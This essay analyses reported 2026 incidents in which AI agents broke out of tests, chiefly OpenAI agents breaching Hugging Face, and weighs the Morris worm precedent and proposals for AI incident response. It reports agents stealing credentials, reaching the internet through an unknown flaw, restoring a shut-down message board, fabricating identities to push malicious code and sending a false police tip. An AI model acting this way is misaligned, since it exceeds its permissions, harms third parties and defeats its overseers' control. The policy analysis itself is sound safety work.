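| SEI's AI Security Incident Response Team | AI developers, vendors and researchers | A flaw in an AI system, or an attack on one | None to compel | Announced in 2023 |
| CISA, under its 2025 playbook | Companies that choose to share information | A flaw in an AI system, or an attack on one | Can order patches on civilian federal systems only | Smaller staff since 2025; two exercises in 2024 |
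| NIST, NSA and CISA reporting channels | Developers of advanced agents | A control incident or near-miss | None; reporting is voluntary | Existing agencies; guidance published in October 2026 |
| Gold Eagle | Vendors, infrastructure operators, agencies | A software flaw found with AI | None; participation is voluntary | Launched in summer 2026 |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | The state and its residents | A critical safety incident | Receives compulsory reports; attorney general can seek fines | Existing emergency agency |
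| Super Intelligence Force | The President | Any incident involving an advanced model | Advisory, though members run agencies with powers | Has a chair and vice-chair; reporting process unfinished in mid-November |
| White House accord | The public, through six companies | Continuous monitoring | Not binding | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| US–China channel | The two governments | A serious incident, not yet publicly defined | Notification only | Under construction in November 2026 |

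### Recognising an emergency

Several researchers had worked on a response plan before the summer's breaches. A July 2025 RAND report by Somani and colleagues focused on how people would discover a loss of control and what should happen next. They found that detection depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with few independent checks. A model may behave differently in a test than in real use, and anyone can download an open model and alter it without anyone monitoring the changes. Companies' published safety frameworks also had no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

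The recommendations by Somani and colleagues leave detection mainly to developers, who would use better benchmarks and criteria agreed with governments. Developers would also decide when to raise the alarm, following written procedures that they practise regularly. Governments would consider making reports compulsory, track large computing resources, and protect employees who report a danger their company is hiding. After raising the alarm, developers would contain the system with measures prepared in advance. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

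A threshold written beforehand might have made OpenAI's on-call staff stop the run after the June alert, which supports Somani and colleagues' emphasis on procedures. But they assign their recommendations to broad groups such as "governments" and "AI developers", so a company that followed all of them could still be unsure which office to call.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, in their February 2026 report for the Institute for Security and Technology, tried to supply the missing thresholds with indications and warning, a method intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. Analysts first list the behaviour that would precede the threat, called indicators. They then collect documented cases of it, called indications, and raise the warning level as these accumulate.

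The report lists seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals while appearing to follow instructions;
- manipulating users or operators;
- deceiving people about facts;
- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement;
- acquiring resources without authorisation;
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation;
- drifting gradually away from intended behaviour.

At Level 1, researchers see such behaviour only in experiments. Level 2 involves isolated cases, and Level 3 involves several incidents with a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4, the last before corrective measures fail, involves widespread incidents, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or three or more indicators in one case.

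Developers, researchers and users would supply the evidence, and policymakers would use the levels to decide when to step in. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say less about who would do what after that, and promise concrete measures in later publications. People would need to agree on the indicators and match safeguards to the levels before an emergency. The Institute has run two tabletop exercises with elements of a loss of control, and the results suggested that participants had a poor understanding of the consequences.

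It isn't always clear which level applies. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), Ritika Verma, one of the report's authors, said the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. The report's criteria concern the number of incidents, concealment and harm, so the two tests can give different results. OpenAI's agents did measurable harm at Hugging Face and arguably showed three indicators, since they stole credentials, tried to make their answers look legitimate and regained access after a shutdown. That suggests Level 4, but OpenAI could still switch them off, and the Institute chose Level 2. The levels may work well for briefing a minister, but an official who had to justify closing a data centre would want a clearer test.

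### Stopping a system, by accident or by design

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition of loss of control in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". A response plan is useful only in the extremely costly cases. If recovery is impossible, people needed to have acted earlier, by building infrastructure that an AI system could not take over, such as hardware that refuses commands without cryptographic authorisation and power plants that people can shut down by hand. Such measures could turn an impossible case into an extremely costly one.

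Gruetzemacher divides the extremely costly cases by cause. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems interact too fast or depend on one another too closely, but none is trying to escape. For these cases he recommends circuit-breakers, modelled on those that halt share trading in a crash or shut down a nuclear reactor. They should act automatically and be easy to reset, and if a breaker itself fails, the system should disconnect. In an adversarial case, the AI is working against its operators. Here he recommends escalating in steps, with higher officials authorising each harsher measure and keeping it in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone.

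The severity of an incident determines how far responders may go:

- **Class 0** calls for measures within a single facility, such as isolating a system or switching it off.
- **Class 1** justifies closing computing clusters or whole cloud regions, cutting parts of the network, or disabling robots.
- **Class 2** justifies shutting down critical infrastructure, including electricity, even though this could disrupt food, water and medicine for billions of people.

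Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides copies of itself on consumer devices, monitors the news, and restarts when reports suggest that the restrictions are easing. After containing the system, responders would therefore have to remove the threat before reconnecting anything, and they might have to replace some networks altogether.

In this scheme, facility operators act first, then national authorities with the power to order shutdowns, then several governments together. All of them need authority and equipment in advance. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes the councils that CISA created in July for infrastructure owners. Some of the planning could take place in those councils, though they only give advice.

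Gruetzemacher leaves out detection and verification, and argues that the response should work even if both work badly. This argument is hard to accept for circuit-breakers. A stock exchange can halt trading automatically because it measures prices continuously and can recognize a crash. OpenAI could have stopped its agents on any day in early July, but it lacked a signal that somebody would act on. Class 2 has a similar weakness, since Gruetzemacher wants very confident verification before anyone cuts the power but concedes that verification may not come quickly.

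Officials in the middle of an incident would also not know whether they faced one of his costly cases or an impossible one, so they might give up too early or accept enormous damage in a hopeless attempt to regain control. By his definition, the Hugging Face breach was not a loss of control, because OpenAI regained control at fairly low cost. He calls such cases "sub-LOC", and they would need at most a Class 0 response. A responder built only for the catastrophes he counts as loss of control would have had no incidents to handle in 2026 and little chance to practise.

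### A legal duty to report within a day

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes giving a government agency legal powers over the whole process. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He bases his proposal on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, three fields where a single failure could kill thousands of people.

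Before releasing an advanced model to the public, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim in it might be that the model can't help an amateur attack the electricity grid. Any later event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, even if it did no harm. This would settle in advance most arguments about what to report.

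The developer would then have to notify the agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, perhaps through a phone line staffed day and night. The agency would coordinate an emergency response if needed. Afterwards it could demand documents and access to the model to find the cause, and order all relevant developers to change their safety procedures.

These deadlines are normal in the fields Ortega borrows from. Nuclear plants must report an event within one to 24 hours, depending on its severity, and laboratories must report an escaped organism within 24 hours. Lasting fixes take longer, even where an agency can order them. After a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began research that led to new fire rules in 1980.

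A developer could try to limit its duties by making as few claims as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A larger gap is that his proposal covers only publicly released models, while the breach of Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches all happened during tests. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too. After 2026, excluding internal use would make little sense.

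The 24-hour limit also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. According to Hoefer, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. With a 24-hour rule, the police would have heard days sooner, but Anthropic would still have taken two months to notice.

| Proposal | Who detects | Who decides | Who acts | What must exist beforehand |
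|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Developers, with more outside checks | Developers, under practised procedures | Developers, coordinating with governments | A shared definition, thresholds, containment methods |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Developers, researchers and users | Policymakers, guided by warning levels | Largely left open | Agreed indicators, and safeguards for each level |
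| Gruetzemacher | Outside the proposal's scope | Automatic breakers, or officials of rising rank | Facility operators, national authorities, several governments | Breakers, legal authority, resilient infrastructure |
| Ortega | Developers | A government agency | The agency, with companies and other agencies | A law, national security cases, round-the-clock contacts |

### A coordinator or a body with powers

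CERT's founders chose a coordinator that promised confidentiality and could not compel anyone. Somani and colleagues would keep much of that approach and possibly add a duty to report. Ortega wants an agency that can demand access and require repairs. Gruetzemacher's national circuit-breakers go further, because someone would need legal authority to shut down AI systems across whole industries.

A voluntary coordinator for AI would depend on reports from developers who have good reasons to keep quiet. Most of CERT's callers were victims who wanted help, but a developer that reports its agents for breaking into another company may be admitting to something a court will punish. CNA reported that AI companies often disclosed the breakouts of 2026 weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

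Defenders of a coordinator can answer that people speak more freely to an office that can't punish them. Hoefer points out that a candid report that details what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to a prosecutor or a plaintiff as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. If the office could punish them, people would be most likely to withhold reports of near-misses, because nobody else knows about them. A coordinator could also start work within weeks, whereas Congress would have to pass a law before an agency could compel anything.

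The Super Intelligence Force has already run into this conflict. In October it threatened developers that failed to report. By November its officials were urging agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which had been preparing legal action against AI companies over product safety, sits on the Force, so a company that reports to the Force is also informing its own regulator.

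The same objection applies even more strongly to an agency like Ortega's, which would receive the reports, investigate the companies and order the changes. One answer is to separate these jobs, as in American aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules. An AI coordinator could receive compulsory reports, including near-misses, and promise not to use them to punish the company that sent them. Regulators would have to gather their own evidence. This would protect candour less than a voluntary system would, but companies could no longer stay silent.

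Another objection to the power to shut systems down is that a false alarm would hurt businesses and hospitals that depend on a model, and that a government could threaten a shutdown to punish a company it disliked. Supporters can reply that most orders would be narrow. Stopping one company's test runs for a few hours is a Class 0 measure in Gruetzemacher's scheme, and a court could review anything longer.

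The breaches of 2026 make a stronger case for compulsory reporting than for compulsory shutdown. OpenAI stopped its runs once its responders understood the danger, and there is no sign that any developer refused to stop its agents. Earlier reports and outside access to the logs would probably have helped more than an order to shut down. But a company that disputed the danger or feared falling behind its competitors might refuse to stop, and a government would want the legal power to order a shutdown in place before that happened.

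An order to the developer would achieve little if the model was running on somebody else's machines, as an open model might be. The responder would then have to contact the cloud companies and network operators that supply its computing power, some of them abroad. These would also be the most useful contacts for a coordinator to have in place before an incident.

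## How far the comparison with 1988 holds

People who bring up the Morris worm in discussions of AI seldom set out the whole argument. It has four premises:

1. The first serious incident does limited harm, so society can recover from it.
2. People notice the incident during the event or soon afterwards, and work out what happened.
3. Experts outside the responsible organisation can analyse the cause and make the repairs.
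4. A response organisation follows before a worse incident occurs.

If all four premises hold, a government can wait for the first AI loss of control and build a responder afterwards, as DARPA did in 1988. If one fails, waiting might still work, but the 1988 case is no longer much reason to expect that. The conclusion is also less certain than any single premise. If, for illustration, each premise has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent.

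### Limited harm

The worm did little lasting harm because Morris had not written it to destroy anything. Computer experts told GAO that a slightly enhanced version could have erased files on infected computers, or stayed hidden for weeks while it changed information on them. Users would have noticed erased files, and sites with recent backups could have restored much of what they lost. Hidden changes would probably have been worse for a research network, because scientists would not have known which results to trust or which backups were unaltered.

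GAO did not name the experts or describe the changes they had in mind, but their claim is easy to believe because the worm could already run commands on every machine it entered. In the break-ins of November and December 1988, human intruders went further than the worm had, adding accounts and modifying system routines so that they could return after a site had closed the original hole.

Most of the people who depended on the Internet in 1988 were researchers, so even a destructive worm would have had a limited effect on the rest of society. The first premise was therefore fairly safe, whatever Morris put in his program, but it is much less safe now. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* lists public utilities, financial firms, hospitals and communications systems among the organisations at greater risk as more capable AI becomes available.

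The agents that broke into Hugging Face could also have done more harm than they did. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they gained the ability to change the company's private source code, but the company found no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets. Other developers download these files, so tampering could have spread the damage to many other organisations. The harm stayed small partly because the agents happened to be after information about how their test was scored, and tampering would not have helped them get it.

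Other programs that got out of control have been far more expensive than the Morris worm. Martin cites two from 2017: WannaCry, which Western governments blamed on North Korea, and NotPetya, which they blamed on Russia. He calls them "malicious accidents" because nobody thinks either state intended all the damage. WannaCry hit British hospitals and German railway stations, and NotPetya hit the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. Society recovered from both, though at great expense.

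### Being noticed and understood

In *The Morris Worm* (2003), a retrospective in a computer security magazine, Orman concluded that the worm was designed to be "ubiquitous and unnoticed". People noticed it because its limit on extra copies failed. If the limit had worked, most hosts would have run about one copy each, and their users might have seen nothing unusual.

Administrators could still have found traces, because the worm left entries in mail logs and, Orman notes, copies of its first-stage program on machines where an attack had failed. But Cornell's logs had held such traces for two weeks before anyone looked, so the experts' estimate that a better worm could have stayed hidden for weeks seems reasonable. The second premise held in 1988 largely because of programming mistakes.

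People also understood the code much better than they understood Morris's purpose. The appeals court accepted that he wanted to show that network security was poor. The Foundation for American Innovation's commentary of August 2026 says he wanted to gauge the size of the network, while Orman treats his purpose as unknown. This uncertainty did not slow the clean-up, because every copy did the same things whatever Morris had intended. An AI agent's purpose matters more to responders, who need to predict what it will do once they block its first route.

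Investigators had better evidence of purpose in 2026 than in 1988, because the agents had left written messages and records of their reasoning. METR used these to correct OpenAI's first explanation of the attack. Such evidence will be less useful if future agents do not write their reasoning down, or write something misleading. The 2026 evidence also did not help OpenAI notice the attack in time. Hugging Face had recognised that its intruder was an AI agent but, Axios reported, did not know which model was behind it.

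An attack could also have gone unnoticed during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. Nextgov/FCW's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026) reported that agents took unauthorised actions on the public internet in 10 of the institute's 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source program to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused, but if they had approved the code, it could have reached the program's users before anyone at the institute knew about it.

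### Outside analysis and repair

Anyone with an infected machine in 1988 had a complete copy of the worm, and Berkeley's programmers had the source code of the programs it exploited. Outside experts could do much less without source code, as Livermore found during the break-ins later that year.

After an attack by an AI agent, the victim and the developer each hold part of the evidence. The victim has a record of what the agent did on its systems, while the developer has the agent's instructions, its written reasoning and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Hugging Face reconstructed the events on its own machines, but its chief executive still had to ask OpenAI to release details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. METR saw much more, but only because OpenAI invited it,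 and on OpenAI's terms.

Even a captured copy of an AI model's weights would be less useful than a captured copy of the worm. Programmers could translate the worm's machine code back into a language they could read. Researchers with a model's weights can run the model and study its behaviour, but they cannot translate billions of numbers into a readable list of instructions.

The worm was also a fixed program. Orman points out that its copies received no information from one another and that it could not infect a computer without a compiler. Removing the compiler was therefore enough to protect a computer, because the worm could not find another way to build itself. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, traded hacking methods on a message board and found a way to restore the board after staff shut it down, as company engineers described in Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face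 accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026).

To reach Hugging Face, the agents first got onto the internet by exploiting an unknown flaw in an internal service that manages software packages. They then took over another company's code-testing environment to use as a base, and finally exploited two flaws in Hugging Face's systems for processing datasets. A patch at any of these points would have blocked that route, but the agents might have looked for another.

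Most of the security specialists whom Nextgov/FCW interviewed did not think such agents had made existing defences obsolete. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress said an attack by an agent would play out much like one by a person at a keyboard. The agents relied on familiar techniques, such as stealing credentials and moving between connected systems, but worked faster and on a larger scale.

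This argument supports the third premise for the victim's machines, but the premise largely fails for the model. Outsiders can close holes, replace credentials and separate networks without knowing who or what the attacker is. They cannot do much about the agent, and the developer may not know how to correct its behaviour either. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that the best scientists and engineers still do not know how to prevent such an incident. Switching an agent off may end one attack, but the same model could behave the same way the next time somebody runs it.

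### An institution in time

CERT had years to learn its job before it faced anything much worse than the Morris worm. The two DECnet worms of its first year did limited damage, and the worldwide outbreaks of Melissa and ILOVEYOU came more than ten years after its founding. If somebody had released a destructive worm in December 1988, CERT's four part-time staff could have answered the telephone and looked for experts, but they had no tested procedures.

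AI developers and governments may have much less time. In July 2026 experts told Axios (*OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026) that open models would be able to repeat the attack within months. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said that removing such a model's safeguards was "trivial". The experts work in defence against hackers, and their forecast may prove too early. But even if it is off by a year or two, a new responder would still have far less time than CERT had.

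Commercial pressure is another difference from 1988, when nobody was trying to sell a successor to the worm. Axios reported in its cybersecurity newsletter that Altman was in Washington in late July to push for the quick release of the latest model, one of those that had just broken into Hugging Face.

The first part of the premise looks stronger, since governments responded to the breach. Fortune (2026) reported that some AI security experts had expected policymakers to act only after a real incident, a "Three Mile Island for AI". About three months after OpenAI's admission, the US government had a Super Intelligence Force and guidance on reporting incidents, but the Force was still designing its reporting process in mid-November. DARPA also announced a team in 1988 well before the team was ready for a serious attack.

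### Four positions and their weak points

Joyce made his comparison on 5 August 2026, on a panel at the Black Hat security conference. According to Nextgov/FCW, he said he had to go back to the Morris worm to find something equivalent in "how it's going to change the way we think". His comparison was therefore about the breach's effect on how people think about their infrastructure, a qualification that shorter versions of the quotation leave out. He also admitted that he had wrongly expected language models to help hackers mainly with convincing emails and fake images.

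Martin makes the best objection to that ranking. He considers the harm from the test incidents negligible, and points out that in the same weeks Iran appears to have come close to disrupting water supplies in the United States through a cyberattack that had nothing to do with AI. WannaCry and NotPetya did far more damage than the Morris worm or the breach at Hugging Face. Joyce could reply that the worm changed people's habits without doing lasting damage. But a ranking based on future influence is a prediction, and it will take years to see whether Joyce is right.

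Jacob Bruggeman, a historian and non-resident fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, probably wrote the foundation's commentary. Its writer mentions having spent five years writing a book about hacking in the modern United States, and according to the foundation's biographical page, *Jacob Bruggeman*, Bruggeman is completing a book on how hackers influenced American politics and institutions.

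The commentary's author builds on Charles Perrow's 1984 theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that even flawless management cannot prevent accidents in sufficiently complex systems, and suggested that society might redesign or abandon some technologies. The author replies that society may accept an accident if it costs less than rebuilding the technology, and can learn from it. The author considers an accident a "gift" when investigators can work out what happened. The author would therefore rather build the capacity to respond than prohibit whole categories of experiments.

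That comparison of harms works only if the harm from an accident is limited, and the harm from an irreversible loss of control might not be. The author partly concedes this, writing that potentially catastrophic failures justify keeping the consequences small, that malicious actors will not disclose their methods, and that there is no time for another 15 years of institution-building. There are also options besides prohibition and response. After the GitHub incident, for example, the AI Security Institute kept its tests and supervised them more closely.

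Martin starts with the agent's owner, comparing agents to badly behaved small children, whose parents are responsible if they fail to set boundaries. He takes the principle from the military researcher Jack Watling, who argues that a commander is equally accountable for killing civilians whether he uses a bomb or a swarm of robots. If courts and regulators adopted this rule, developers would have a reason to watch their agents before anything went wrong.

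The rule requires somebody to identify the owner, though. Hugging Face could not do that until OpenAI came forward, and a person running an open model anonymously might never come forward. Schneier suggested that the same breach by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis, which no domestic court could have settled. Compensation also cannot restore control once people have permanently lost it, even if it pays for rebuilt machines. Martin himself expects the principle to be very hard to apply.

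People who want to prepare in advance are most concerned about that last case. Among them, Somani and colleagues warn that containment may come too late, and Gruetzemacher writes of "impossible" cases. If either is right about even a small share of cases, a responder founded after the first incident could be too late.

Nobody has experienced an AI loss of control, so planners cannot check their assumptions against one. They may spend heavily on the wrong precautions or create shutdown powers that do harm in a false alarm. The foundation's commentary paraphrases the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke's warning that no plan survives first contact with the enemy. That is a reason to practise and revise plans, and there is some evidence from 1988 that practice helps. Many of the procedures DARPA used that November came from a false alarm in May, although the May alarm was over a rumour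 of a different kind of threat.

### Lessons that carry over

A known contact is as useful now as in 1988, because victims of any attack lose time looking for the right person to call. The contact would now have to take calls from developers as well as victims. Developers also need to know whom to call at the organisations their agents enter. OpenAI's email to an Australian government inbox was a poor substitute because staff read the inbox once a day.

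Responders also still need a way to verify fixes. In 1988 managers could not tell who had written a patch, and the danger is greater when an agent can invent a plausible programmer, as one did in the British tests. Joyce argued that organisations should install manufacturers' patches on internet-facing devices at once, without testing them, because AI may let attackers exploit a flaw before the tests are finished. He accepts the risk of failures like the outage that a faulty CrowdStrike update caused in 2024. Organisations that follow his advice will have even more need to be sure that a patch comes from the manufacturer.

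A separate communication channel matters because disconnecting, as in 1988, is a quick defence that also cuts people off from advice. Responders to the Morris worm could discuss it on any working machine because it did not intercept private mail. OpenAI's agents, however, obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The backup channel for an AI incident should therefore be one that an agent inside the network cannot read, and staff should practise using it.

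Responders need to establish trust before an emergency, because they have little time to check strangers during one. Hugging Face's responders also needed the trust of AI providers, because the providers' safeguards could not distinguish them from attackers. OpenAI later added the company to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access to its models. The Institute for Security and Technology reported an argument that such safeguards had hindered Hugging Face's investigation more than they had hindered OpenAI's agent. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI had deliberately turned off some of the agent's safeguards, but it still shows why providers should approve emergency responders in advance.

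### Lessons that do not

The volunteers of 1988 could start work without anyone's permission, but equally skilled volunteers would have little to examine in an AI loss of control unless the developer shared its records. Responders would need to have agreements on access to logs and models, or a legal right to them, in place before an incident.

Removing the intruder was also simpler in 1988. Once a host's manager had killed the worm, patched the host, and dealt with weak passwords and trusted machines, the host was reasonably safe. After an attack by AI agents, responders also have to look for stolen credentials and for footholds on other companies' services. They then have to ask the developer whether every version of the model has stopped, and they can't easily check the answer.

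CERT's purely voluntary arrangement does not carry over either, because AI developers have reasons to keep quiet that most of CERT's callers did not have. Copying the gradual way CERT gained experience would also be risky. CERT's staff learned from incidents that were mostly much smaller than the worm. An AI responder might be able to learn from smaller incidents too, but only if developers reported them.

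### Learning from one mild case

People remember the Morris worm partly because it makes a good story, with a known culprit, a quick recovery and a new institution at the end. Anyone who chooses it as a precedent already knows that it ended well. A list of all the programs that spread further than their makers intended would also include NotPetya.

One case can establish little about the next. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every underlying rate was equally likely at the start, estimates the chance of another success after *s* successes in *n* trials as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If 1988 counts as one mild incident in one trial, the rule gives a 2/3 chance that the next will be mild. Counting the four cases of 2026 (Hugging Face, Services Australia, Anthropic's tests and the British test) as mild too raises the chance to 6/7, or about 86 percent.

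Even that is probably too confident. The rule holds only if future incidents resemble past ones and nobody selected the cases for their outcome, but AI agents are becoming more capable. The four cases of 2026 are ones that somebody detected and disclosed, and all but the Australian one are known to have begun in security tests, so they are neither a random sample nor fully independent. The absence of the most extreme losses of control from history is only weak evidence that they are unlikely, because people can look back only on a history they have survived.

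A mild incident can also fail to change people's habits, as the AI Security Institute's own unwatched test showed. Similarly, fifteen years after the worm, Orman described security on the Internet as never having been more than "a vague intention".

GAO's consultants considered what the worm would have done with a few changes. As a partial remedy, investigators could do the same for every AI incident that ends well. At Hugging Face, the agents had enough access to alter private source code and would have needed only a task that gave them a reason to do it.
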